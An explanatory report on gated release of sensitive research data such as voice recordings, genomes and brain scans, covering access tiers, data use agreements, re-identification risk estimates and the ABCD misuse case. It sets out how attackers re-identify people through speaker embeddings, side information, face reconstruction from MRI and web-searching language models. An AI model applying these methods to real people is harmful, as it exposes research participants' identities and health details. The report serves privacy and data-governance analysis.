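# Gated release of sensitive datasets: access tiers, data use agreements and the evidence that they prevent re-identification and misuse

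## What gated release is and what it is meant to prevent

Gated release means making a dataset available only to people who meet stated conditions. Research bodies use it for records about people that are valuable to science and hard to make anonymous, such as voice recordings, face images, brain scans and genomes. Some holders ask for a verified login and a ticked box, others have a committee read every proposal, and a few never let the data leave their own computers. Most also require users to accept a contract.

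The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) released the UK COVID-19 Vocal Audio Dataset in two versions, one open and one gated. It collected the recordings between March 2021 and March 2022 from 72,999 adults who had taken a coronavirus test, so that researchers could check whether software can detect an infection from sound. Each volunteer recorded coughs, three sharp out-breaths and one sentence, "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions. Anyone can download the coughs and breaths, along with test results, symptoms and broad age groups. The open version leaves out the spoken sentence, because undistorted speech can count as sensitive biometric information and could identify the speaker. To use the sentences, a researcher must apply to UKHSA, get approval and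 sign a data sharing contract.

A university group that wants to test an earlier claim about detecting COVID-19 from speech should clearly get the recordings. The decision is harder for a company that wants tens of thousands of British voices to train a speech synthesiser, or an insurer that wants to screen callers for asthma. Neither would need to know any speaker's name, so deciding whether the recordings are anonymous does not settle who should get them.

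### Degrees of access, and who the parties are

An access tier is a level of access with its own version of the data and its own conditions of entry. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes the three tiers used by the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body. Under open access, anyone can download the data, usually without giving a name. Under registered access, anyone who proves who they are and accepts standard terms can use the data, and nobody reviews what they plan to do with it. *Registered access*, a paper on the alliance's model, divides this process into authentication, in which users prove their identity; attestation, in which they declare that they meet the requirements and will keep to the terms; and authorisation, in which they receive permission. In practice, registered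 tiers often also require some evidence that the person is a genuine researcher. Under controlled access, a data access committee checks each applicant's identity and approves or refuses the request case by case, depending on whether the proposed research falls within the uses permitted for the dataset.

Some releases fall between open and gated. The Institute of Medicine's *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data* (2015), by Khaled El Emam and Bradley Malin, describes a "quasi-public" release, in which anyone can download the files after accepting terms online.

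Deciding who gets access is separate from deciding whether they may take a copy of the data. With a download, the user holds participant-level data (a separate record for each person) on a machine that the data holder cannot see. A secure analysis environment, or enclave, is a computer system in which approved users analyse data that they may not take out. They write their code there and ask to export results, and a person or program first inspects the files to make sure that they contain no participant-level data. This inspection is called output checking, and the checkpoint is often called an airlock. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, think such an enclave may be the most secure arrangement. A holder can also mix tiers within one collection. Bridge2AI-Voice offers computed features of its recordings on one site, but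 the raw audio requires institutional sign-off, according to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026).

Gated release involves four parties. The participant gave a recording or blood sample and signed a consent form. The data holder keeps the dataset and sets the terms. The recipient institution, normally a university or company, vouches for its staff and often signs alongside them. The individual user does the analysis, sometimes with a team whose members have signed nothing. The *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement* covers those members by making the researcher who signs responsible for the whole team's conduct.

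A data use agreement (DUA) is the contract between the data holder and the recipient that sets what the recipient may do with the data. It also goes by other names, such as material transfer agreement or data use certification. A prohibited-use clause in a DUA or licence forbids named purposes, such as identifying people or cloning a voice.

De-identified data no longer contain names or other listed identifiers, but it may still be possible to identify people in them. Pseudonymised data are de-identified data in which each person has a code that the holder can link back to that person.

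### Four different harms

Gating is supposed to limit at least four harms, and a measure that works well against one can be useless against another. People who defend gating often obscure these differences by talking about "privacy" or "misuse" in general.

Re-identification means linking a record in a de-identified dataset to a known person. El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012) give two real cases in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*. In one, a researcher identified the insurance claims of the governor of Massachusetts. In the other, somebody found a neighbour in a hospital prescription database that was about to go to a commercial data broker. Such an attack needs only basic facts about the target, the kind a colleague or ex-spouse would know. For the cream-tea sentences, the equivalent would be matching a recording to a podcast or voicemail from a named person.

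Someone can also learn a sensitive fact about a known person without finding their record, which is called attribute disclosure. The Institute of Medicine paper illustrates this with an invented table in which five men were born in 1967 and all five had a blood test that doctors often order for people with symptoms of a heart attack. Anyone who knows that Almond Zipf is in the table and was born that year can infer that he had the test, without knowing which row is his. Genetic data can allow attribute disclosure even when only summary statistics are published. An attacker who has a person's genotype can estimate whether that person was among the cases or the controls of a study, and membership among the cases reveals the diagnosis. The attack becomes less effective as the groups grow, and according to the paper, statistics on common variants are safe to publish for studies with more than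 1,000 participants.

Recipients can also use data in forbidden ways without identifying anyone. Suppose a company obtains the UKHSA sentences for a stated study of respiratory illness and uses them to train a voice-cloning model. No speaker is identified, and if a fraudster later uses the model to impersonate people, those people may never have been in the dataset.

A real case with the same structure came to light in January 2026. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has collected brain scans, test scores and DNA from more than 11,000 American children, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to the data. A New York Times investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), reported that a group of fringe researchers had used the data in at least 16 papers that claimed to find biological differences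 in intelligence between races. According to the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth*, a professor named Bryan Pesta gave NIH misleading information to get the data, used them for purposes outside the approved application and passed them to an unauthorised person. Pesta denies misleading NIH. The study's scientists dispute part of the newspaper's account and say that Pesta published no ABCD papers himself. No child's name came out, but families who spoke to the newspaper said that they would never have agreed to take part had they known.

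The remaining harm is leakage to outsiders, in which data reach someone not covered by any agreement through theft, a careless upload or a favour to a friend. Pesta told university investigators that he had uploaded genetic data from another child study, the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, to a foreign DNA laboratory without NIH's approval, in order to predict the children's skin colour. He and a graduate student had analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, and he could not say for certain whether the student had kept a copy. Old copies remain a risk even after a data holder stops allowing downloads. UK Biobank, a large British health database that has had breaches, began restricting analysis to its platform in 2024, but Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that many research groups still hold patient-level data from before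 the change.

Downstream misuse is the umbrella term for harmful or forbidden use of the data, or of copies and models made from them, after release.

### Putting a number on re-identification

For re-identification, though not for the other harms, there is a standard way to reason about how much protection each measure buys. El Emam and Malin split the risk from a deliberate attack into two factors:

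Pr(re-identification) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(success given an attempt)

The chance of success comes from the data. In the simplest method, an analyst groups together all records that share the same values on the details an attacker might know, such as sex and year of birth, and divides one by the size of the group. The five men born in 1967 each get 1/5, or 0.2. If the holder publishes five-year bands instead of exact years, the group in the same table grows to eight and the figure falls to 0.125. For open data the authors advise looking at the most exposed record, since someone out to prove a point will go for it. For gated data they accept an average across records, usually with the added condition that no single record exceeds 0.33. (The open version of the UKHSA dataset meets a similar floor: the team blurred or removed personal details until each combination fitted at least three people.)

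The chance that a recipient will try to re-identify people depends on what the contract forbids, how closely anyone monitors the recipient, and what the recipient would gain, so it cannot be estimated from the data alone.

Two further equations cover events that nobody plans. An analyst may recognise someone by accident, and the data may fall into an attacker's hands through a breach:

Pr(re-identification) = Pr(acquaintance) × Pr(success given an acquaintance)

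Pr(re-identification) = Pr(breach) × Pr(success given a breach)

Mallon, Häring and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework*, applied all three to clinical trial data the drug company Novartis shared with the University of Oxford. They took Pr(acquaintance) as 1 − (1 − v)^150, where 150 is a common estimate of how many people one person knows and v is roughly the chance that any one of them took part. For breaches they used published rates. For example, the Institute of Medicine paper reports that 19 percent of US health care organisations surveyed in 2010, and 27 percent in 2012, said they had had a breach within the previous year. The overall risk is the largest of the three results, and Mallon and colleagues required it to stay below 0.09, the threshold the European Medicines Agency recommends for publishing trial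 data.

In this example, a holder sends de-identified clinic records to one research group. The inputs are made up, except for the 27 percent breach rate just mentioned. The chance that someone in the group tries to identify a patient is 0.4 without a contract and 0.1 with one. An attempt has a 0.3 chance of succeeding after light de-identification and a 0.1 chance after heavier de-identification. For simplicity, the chance of success is the same in all three kinds of event. With v at 0.002, Pr(acquaintance) is about 0.26.

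| Measures in place | Deliberate attack | Accidental recognition | Breach | Overall (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, light de-identification | 0.120 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.120 |
| Contract, light de-identification | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| No contract, heavier de-identification | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| Contract, heavier de-identification | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

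The contract cuts the risk from a deliberate attack to a quarter of its previous level, but the overall risk falls by only about a third, because a promise not to identify anyone doesn't reduce the risk from theft or from an analyst recognizing a relative by chance. De-identification lowers the risk in every column. In practice, the effects of these controls are harder to separate. A contract can also require encryption and staff training, which make a breach less likely, and a secure analysis environment can also make re-identification harder if users cannot bring in a voter list or take a recording out.

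Risk is harder to reduce for voice recordings, because putting ages into bands does not change how a person sounds. An attacker who has another recording of the speaker may still have a high chance of success, whatever the holder does to the accompanying table. A holder who wants to release raw speech therefore has to rely mostly on keeping Pr(attempt) and Pr(breach) low, and Pr(attempt) is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Mallon and colleagues obtained it by converting a checklist of controls into a "conservative subjective probability". *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) had to extend its literature review beyond medicine because so few attempts on patient data are published. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) adds a factor for the chance that an attacker gets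 into a secure environment at all, and puts it near zero because researchers must pass several screening points. That estimate is inferred from how the system is supposed to work, and a record of actual attempts would be much stronger evidence.

The formula also doesn't measure the other harms. A company can train a voice-cloning model on unnamed voices without raising Pr(re-identification), so a dataset can comfortably pass the 0.09 test and still allow the use its speakers would mind most. The formula doesn't cover attribute disclosure either. For that, El Emam and Malin recommend an ethics review of each proposed analysis, which is possible only if access is gated.

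### The Five Safes

Data holders, especially in Britain, often organise these decisions with a broader checklist called the Five Safes. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) traces it to the Office for National Statistics, which needed a way to describe its laboratory for confidential data. It consists of five questions. Is the project lawful, ethical and sensible (safe projects)? Can the users be trusted (safe people)? How likely are the data themselves to identify someone (safe data)? Does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes (safe settings)? Could the published results disclose anything (safe outputs)? *Using the Five Safes* explains that a holder can work on each question separately but has to judge the answers together, so strict control of people and settings can make up for more detailed data. Ritchie and Tava object in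 *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* that safe projects is a different kind of question, because it asks whether the benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy, while the others concern how to carry out that judgement. The framework is still in official use, and the UK government's July 2026 guidance on human genomic data follows it, according to the Health Research Authority's statement *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

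### The argument for gating, premise by premise

The case for gated release depends on four empirical claims: removing names is not enough to prevent re-identification, vetting selects careful users, contracts deter misuse, and data holders can detect and punish breaches. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

If removing names were enough to protect people, the holder could strip the identifiers and publish. Holders can test this by attacking the data as released, using outside information that a real attacker could get, and some regulators recommend that they commission such tests. For ordinary health records, El Emam and Malin cite a systematic review in which attacks had a high success rate only where the holder had done no de-identification or had fallen short of good practice. They treat genomes separately because the usual blurring distorts long sequences too much. In speech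 recordings, speakers can also reveal personal information in what they say. The UKHSA team used software to find the 1,000 sentences in its recordings that departed furthest from the script, checked them by hand, and found personal information in one file.

Vetting is supposed to select people who will behave better than those who would get access without a review. A good test would compare violations under controlled and registered access for data of similar sensitivity, or send committees dummy applications with known faults. Single cases can show only that vetting sometimes fails. NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data in September 2019 and opened an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still running, it approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data. In 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained the same data by faking an affiliation with an American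 university. Committees judge applicants by their credentials and a project description, and a determined applicant can supply both.

Deterrence is the hardest claim to test, because deterred misuse leaves no record. The best evidence would come from comparing similar users with and without a prohibition, or from anonymous surveys of what recipients have done with the data. Court records in the Pesta case show people treating the rules as an obstacle to work around. One collaborator suggested in an email that they "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms". The case suggests that deterrence is weakest among the people whom data holders most want to deter, but it is little evidence about ordinary researchers, who have jobs and reputations to lose and on whom a contract plausibly has far more effect.

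A count of known incidents is poor evidence of how often people break the rules, because it also depends on how often anyone notices. McIntire found government records of at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which data from NIH's genomic repositories were improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or left open to theft. NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, so there has been fewer than one known incident per thousand approvals. But the Government Accountability Office, the US federal watchdog, warned in 2025 that NIH lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly and might be missing violations that researchers do not report. Random audits of recipients would give a better estimate, as would planting traceable records in the data and seeing where they surface. Pesta's misuse of the Philadelphia data drew NIH's attention after the group published a paper, but a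 company that trains a voice model need not publish anything, so its misuse could be harder to detect.

Punishment also has limits. NIH suspended Pesta's access for three years, its most severe penalty up to then, and Cleveland State University fired him. But his collaborators had never been eligible for the data, so they had no access to lose. They kept citing the ABCD Study, about 200 times in a single 2024 book.

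Even if all four claims hold, a gate has drawbacks. Hallaj and colleagues point out that controlled access can exclude people without the backing of a trusted institution, delays everyone else, and depends on a committee that may eventually stop doing its work. The ABCD Study credits its policy of wide sharing with more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles, and a stricter gate would probably have meant fewer. To weigh these drawbacks, a data holder would need to know how long approval takes, who is refused, and which studies never happen as a result.

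## Why voices, faces and genomes stay identifiable without names

Removing names and blurring details such as age does little to disguise a voice, a face or a genome, because the features researchers want to study also identify the person. In *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, an interview study of companies that try to detect illness from speech, one interviewee ruled out changing the voice because "then it's not useful".

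A voice that software could match in principle may still be hard to match in practice if the attacker has to search through many people. The same dataset can therefore be fairly safe against a stranger, while someone who knows a little about the participants can use that knowledge to narrow the search and identify them easily.

### How software recognises a speaker

*A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues, 2025) traces automatic speaker recognition to a system that Texas Instruments built in the early 1970s. Current systems use a neural network trained to tell thousands of speakers apart. The network turns a recording of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network that anyone can download, produces 192 numbers per recording. Two recordings of the same person usually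 give embeddings that lie close together, even if the person says different words in each.

To compare two recordings, the software computes a similarity score from their vectors a and b. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold and treats every pair that scores above it as a match. *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes the same steps in that year's edition of the main public test of voice disguise.

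Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of different-speaker pairs that score above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of same-speaker pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. It is 0% for a perfect recogniser and 50% for one that guesses at random.

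*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured an average equal error rate of 4.6% on clean recordings of people reading audiobooks, with 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. Illness does not necessarily make a voice harder to recognise. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on more than 3,800 people with speech disorders that gave a mean equal error rate of 0.89%. People with dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by damage to the nervous system) were about as recognisable as healthy speakers.

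These figures are useful for comparing recognisers, but they are a poor measure of how well an attack would work. The equal error rate gives false matches and misses the same weight, while an attacker with thousands of candidates would accept many misses to avoid a large number of false matches. Error rates also depend on the test recordings. Leschanowsky and colleagues reviewed 673 papers on speaker recognition and found that in 2020 and 2021 more than half of all evaluations used VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. A significant proportion used only a small part of it, which covers 40 mostly male American speakers whose names begin with E. An error rate from that test may not hold for elderly patients on a poor telephone line.

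### Why the size of the search matters

Suppose an attacker has named recordings of 100,000 people and one unnamed recording from a research dataset. The recogniser has a false match rate of 0.1%, which sounds strict. The expected number of wrong candidates is the size of the pool times the false match rate:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

So even if the right person is in the pool, the attacker gets about 101 names and can't choose among them by threshold alone. The same thing happens with every further recording.

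Side information quickly shrinks the pool of possible speakers. If the dataset lists each speaker's sex, age band and town, an attacker can exclude everyone who does not fit. The pool sizes below are made up.

| What the attacker knows about the speaker | People left in the pool | Expected wrong candidates | Share of candidates who are the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
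| Sex | 50,000 | 50 | 2% |
| Sex and age band | 8,000 | 8 | 11% |
| Sex, age band and town | 80 | 0.08 | 93% |

A rare diagnosis can help identify a person as much as their town can, particularly if patients talk about it publicly. Other details known about a person can be enough to identify them even without a voice recording, as when journalists matched a UK Biobank volunteer to a record.

The last column assumes that the speaker is in the pool and that the software recognises them. If there is only a 1% chance that the speaker is in the pool, the 93% in the bottom row falls to about 11%, because most matches are then false. An attacker who knows that a particular person took part is therefore much more likely to make a correct match than one who has scraped a video site without knowing whether any of its speakers took part. In the risk formula, these factors affect the chance of success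 given an attempt. A data holder can lower that chance by withholding ages and towns, without changing the audio.

The attacker can also raise the threshold for a match. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) used a strict threshold and measured a false match rate of about 4 in 10 million. At that rate, searching 100,000 people would produce only 0.04 wrong candidates per recording. However, at this threshold the software missed about three of every five people it could have found. The example with 100 wrong candidates therefore overstates how well a large pool protects people from an attacker who is content to identify only some of them.

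### Direct tests on clinical speech

Wiepert and colleagues simulated a data recipient who breaks the rules and tries to name as many speakers in a shared dataset as possible, using only the audio. No dataset had the recordings they needed, of the same people in the clinic and in everyday life, so they ran two substitute experiments.

The first used interviews with 7,363 celebrities from the VoxCeleb collections. The team drew a "known" set of 1,000 to 7,205 people, whose names the attacker knows, and an "unknown" set of 150 to 1,000 people with one recording each. Only five people were in both sets. The team repeated each search with 50 random draws.

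With 1,000 known and 163 unknown speakers, the software correctly named about two of the five people to be found and made almost no false matches (0.04 per search on average). With 6,000 known and 1,000 unknown speakers (six million comparisons), it still found about two but also made 2.84 false matches, so a match was more likely to be wrong than right. Telling the attacker that there were exactly five people to find barely helped, reducing false matches per correct match from 1.41 to 1.24.

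But when everyone in the unknown set was also in the known set, even the largest search produced less than one false match for every hundred correct ones. Wiepert and colleagues consider this scenario less realistic, and it is for an attacker who scrapes the web. An insurer that records its customers' calls and covers nearly everyone at a certain clinic would come much closer to it.

The second experiment used recordings from 941 Mayo Clinic patients, nearly all with abnormal speech. The attacker tried to match 55 unknown patients against 500 known ones, again with five people in both sets. The results varied widely with the speaking task that clinicians had asked patients to perform.

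| Task in the shared dataset | False matches per correct match when the attacker holds sentences | False matches per correct match when the attacker holds the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sentence | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Repeating a word | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| Repeating "puh-tuh-kuh" | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Repeating one syllable quickly | 8 | 1.17 |
| Holding "aaah" | 98.5 | 0.39 |

A held vowel was almost impossible to match to ordinary sentences but among the easiest sounds to match to another held vowel. Wiepert and colleagues think vowels are easy to match to each other because they have little intonation or wording to vary between attempts, which leaves the features that differ between people. They suggest that a data holder can reduce the risk by sharing vowels, as long as nobody has published a comparable set with names. Muller and colleagues point out that this condition may already fail.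 Researchers who accept the terms can get VOC-ALS, a set of held vowels and repeated syllables that includes 102 people with motor neurone disease (ALS).

Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is low when the search is large enough. That conclusion is cautious partly because the network had already seen most of the celebrity recordings during training, so it probably recognised them better than it would recognise strangers. Clinical speech also proved harder to match. A third of the sentence matches were wrong after only 27,500 comparisons, although the looser threshold in that experiment may explain part of the gap. But the attacker had no ages, places or diagnoses, and used a recogniser that is now several years old. Wiepert and colleagues warn that better recognisers could raise the risk substantially. The experiments seem to me to support only the narrow claim that an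 outsider with a scraped collection and no side information would struggle, and they are much less reassuring about insiders.

Muller and colleagues reran the method in November 2026 for an unusually exposed group. Their collection, CANDOR, contains 61 sets of recordings, four of which have only one speaker. They tested three of these four speakers against a pool of about 2,300 people. For two of them, between 2% and 14% of the matches were correct. For the third, 82% were correct, but with a single speaker the team could not tell whether the voice or the recording equipment identified the person. When they reduced the pool to one person, nearly every match was correct. That result is close to true by definition, but it describes the position of someone who already suspects a particular patient. The team therefore published only the language and type of illness for these speakers, and kept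 the country, institution and dates under the same access restrictions as the audio.

### Whether spectrograms and other features are safer

Some data holders, such as Bridge2AI-Voice, publish features computed from the audio but restrict access to the audio itself. How much this protects people depends on which features they publish.

A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. It does little to hide who is speaking, because many speaker recognisers begin by converting audio into a type of spectrogram anyway. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) used three recognisers for the attacks in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, and one of them takes this kind of input. People can also rebuild intelligible speech from a detailed spectrogram. It leaves out some information about the timing of the sound waves, but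 engineers have had methods for estimating the missing part since the 1980s, and many speech synthesisers generate a spectrogram first and then turn it into sound. A coarser spectrogram gives a worse reconstruction.

Speaker vectors are rows of numbers designed to identify people, which makes them riskier than they look. Wiepert and colleagues cite a 2021 method for reconstructing a voice from one. Averages over a whole recording, such as mean pitch, are much less risky. Nobody could recover a sentence from them, though they might still help narrow a search, as an age band does.

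### How well speaker anonymisation holds up

Speaker anonymisation software alters a recording so that a different voice appears to say the same words. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a public competition that began in 2020, measures how well this works. Its organisers assume that an attacker has the same software, runs it on other people's speech and trains a speaker recogniser on the results. The higher the recogniser's equal error rate, the better the software protects the speaker, and a rate of 50% would mean that the attacker is guessing.

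In the 2024 edition, 13 teams submitted 36 systems, and six of them reached at least 40%. The best, at 49.5%, transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read out the text, which removed nearly everything except the words. Software identified the speaker's emotion correctly 71% of the time in the original recordings but only 31% of the time afterwards. Guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time.

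The organisers then invited other teams to attack seven of the systems, including four that had scored 40% or more. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers cut the equal error rates by 25% to 44%. A rate of 40% would fall to between 22% and 30%, though the organisers' 2026 account gives a figure above 20% in one passage and below 20% in another. Much of the apparent protection had come from testing the systems against a weak attacker.

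For 2026 the organisers adopted a stronger attacker, trained on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted speech. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, reports results for four older baseline systems. The best scored 21.3%, down from 34% in 2024, and the weakest 4.7%, barely above the 3.9% for untouched speech. *LiveAnon* (2026) cautions against comparing the two years directly because the attackers differ. The 2026 test also adds comparisons between men's and women's voices, which are probably easier to tell apart, so the new attacker may not account for the whole drop.

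Two of the multilingual baselines transcribe the speech and read it out in an artificial voice. One reuses the original speaker's timing, pitch and loudness, with some random changes, and scores 11.8% on average over four languages. The other discards all three and scores 40.5%. A person's rhythm and melody can therefore identify them even when the voice itself has been replaced. But doctors often want to study those features, since slow or monotonous speech can be a symptom.

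Averages also hide differences between individuals. Dufour and colleagues anonymised recordings from 4,949 volunteers and tried to pick each one out of pools of between 21 and 22,024 people, with the right person always in the pool. When the attacker had one utterance from the target, most speakers were hard to find. With five utterances, about 25 seconds of speech on average, the attacker picked out most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts. This matters for pseudonymised datasets, in which an attacker can combine all of one person's recordings. A data holder cannot simply remove the vulnerable speakers, because who is vulnerable depends on the software and the length of speech. Only five people were among the easiest to find under every combination of the two, but 87% were among the easiest under at least one.

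Anonymised recordings of clinical speech can remain useful, but the speakers may still be identifiable. In *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy*, which covers 2,742 speakers, anonymisation raised the equal error rate from 4% to 33%. This increased the number of wrong candidates in a search for one person from about 110 to about 898. The paper treats this as sufficient protection because nobody could practically check so many by hand. But an attacker could start with the highest scores, or use age and diagnosis to discard most of the 898. In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026), clinicians listened to anonymised recordings from assessments of psychological crisis, suicide risk and cleft palate. They found the recordings clinically useful and acceptable to share with outside researchers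 under controls. Clinicians are well placed to judge usefulness, but their approval is little evidence of whether software could still identify the speakers, and it assumed controlled sharing.

### Genomes and brain scans

Researchers in genetics and brain imaging went through similar discoveries earlier, and data holders have had longer to respond.

In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues detected individuals' DNA in pooled samples, even when a person's DNA made up less than 0.1% of the mixture. The same attack can detect a study's participants from its summary statistics, and NIH moved the summary statistics of genetic studies behind controlled access that year. It reopened most of them in 2018, after concluding that the risk was low for most studies, and kept restrictions for sensitive ones. The attack still works under the right conditions, but NIH decided that the protection no longer justified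 the burden of controlling access to most of these statistics.

In January 2013 Melissa Gymrek and colleagues identified nearly 50 people from genomes that anyone could download. They matched the genomes to a public genealogy database to get likely surnames, then searched public records by surname, year of birth and state of residence, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *Genomic Data and Privacy*. The report warns against applying the result to the whole population, because it depends on who appears in genealogy databases and because most NIH collections were not openly available. It also correctly predicted that the risk would spread as the databases grew. In 2018 Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent in a database of 1.28 million people would find a third cousin or closer relative, so an attacker no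 longer needs the target, or anyone with the same surname, to be in the database.

Brain scans can identify people because an MRI scan of the head usually includes the face. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers from their scans and used commercial face recognition software to compare them with photographs of all 84. The software ranked the right photograph first for 70 of them, or 83%. The pool was small, so we can't infer from this how well an attacker would do against a whole city. Many holders now remove or replace the face before sharing a scan, which reduces the risk of a match but doesn't eliminate it. When Schwarz and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 157 volunteers, the software matched 97% of the untouched scans and still matched between 28% and 38% after popular programs had removed the face.

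### Language models and scattered clues

People also reveal their identity through what they say. A patient who talks freely for ten minutes may mention a job, a hospital, a daughter's school and a local flood without giving a name. Until recently, an attacker needed hours of searching to put such clues together. Language models with web access have made this much easier.

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, including 125 with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used widely available models with web search on 24 of the scientists' interviews. The models linked six of the interviews to specific published works, which in some cases was enough to identify the interviewee. These transcripts resemble a research dataset because the participants spoke to an interviewer and Anthropic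 released the transcripts without names.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the approach on more people. In one experiment, they tried to match accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles after hiding the direct links between them. Across their experiments, the best language-model methods found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Older methods found almost none at that level of accuracy. The results may somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do, because the team could only test people whose accounts it could verify, and people who link their own accounts probably reveal more about themselves than average.

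Neither study used voice recordings, but a transcript of free speech contains the same kind of clues, and each clue can reduce the number of voices that a search has to compare. Scripted sentences reveal much less of this information, which is one advantage of the UKHSA recordings over an open-ended clinical interview.

AI companies can train their models to refuse some of these requests. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI trained that model not to identify people by their voices, and that it refused in 98% of the tests where it should have, up from 83% in an early version. This training restrains people who use OpenAI's model, but someone can still download a speaker recognition network such as ECAPA-TDNN and run it on their own computer.

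## Access tiers and the vetting of applicants

An access tier for a voice dataset sets how much of each recording the holder releases and who can get it. If a version reveals little about the speakers, the holder needs to know less about the people who download it.

### What Bridge2AI-Voice holds back

NIH funds Bridge2AI-Voice, which records patients at five sites in the United States and Canada. Many have conditions that can change the voice, such as Parkinson's disease, depression or a growth on the vocal folds. PhysioNet's *New Dataset* (2025) announced version 1.0 in February 2025, with 12,523 recordings from 306 people. Version 2.0 had 19,271 recordings from 442 people. *Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes version 4.0.0, with 48,226 recordings from 1,370 people, about 190 hours of audio.

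PhysioNet, a medical data repository at MIT, carries only features that the project computed from the recordings, and none of these versions contains the audio itself. The project also keeps several other things out of this feature tier.

| Held back from the feature tier | What users get instead | Risk this reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Spectrograms with every second time step removed, and other measurements | Matching or cloning a voice |
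| Speaker vectors | Similarity scores between recordings | Matching a voice |
| Words and detailed features of free speech | Pitch, loudness and summary measurements | Recognising people from what they say |
| Details of medication and substance use | Nothing | Learning a sensitive fact about a known participant |
| Calendar dates and towns | Time intervals, and state or province | Narrowing a search |

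Free-speech and open-response tasks, in which a patient might mention a workplace or a relative, make up about 13% of the audio. The team is withholding the words and detailed features from these tasks until it has reviewed them further. Spectrograms can still help identify a speaker, so the feature tier has its own access controls.

To get the audio, researchers must apply to the project's data access committee. PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Raw Audio Data Access* (2025) gives participants' privacy as the reason. Since March 2026 the project has delivered the files through Synapse, a platform run by the non-profit Sage Bionetworks, and applicants need their institution to sign off. The controlled tier also contains the medication and substance-use details. PhysioNet's notices give an email address for the committee but no criteria for approving requests. Researchers must apply the same way for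 the children's recordings, and PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) limits even the children's features to non-commercial research.

The feature tier has come to include more data over time. *Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2025) removed each participant's state or province from version 2.0.1. Version 4.0.0 includes it, along with 51 further fields, mostly free-text answers from which reviewers had redacted identifying details, and diagnosis tables for rarer conditions such as Huntington's disease. These additions make the data more useful, but a 58-year-old with Huntington's in a small Canadian province shares those details with few other people. As the feature tier includes more of this information, protecting participants depends more on controlling who can access it.

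Withdrawing data is harder than adding it. Version 4.0.0 leaves out 19 people who were in version 3.1, some possibly because their consent or data-sharing status changed and others because none of their recordings passed a new quality check. PhysioNet can block new downloads of an old version, but anyone who already downloaded version 3.1 may still have those 19 people's data.

### Accepting terms on a hosting site

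The lightest kind of gate requires users to log in and accept conditions. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that helps people get information in their own languages, uses one for its voice recordings on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and AI models. Users create an account, agree to share their contact details, accept the terms and download the files. CLEAR Global's *Downloading data for publishing* describes no review of the user or the project. Hugging Face lets a dataset's owner approve requests by hand or have the site approve every request automatically.

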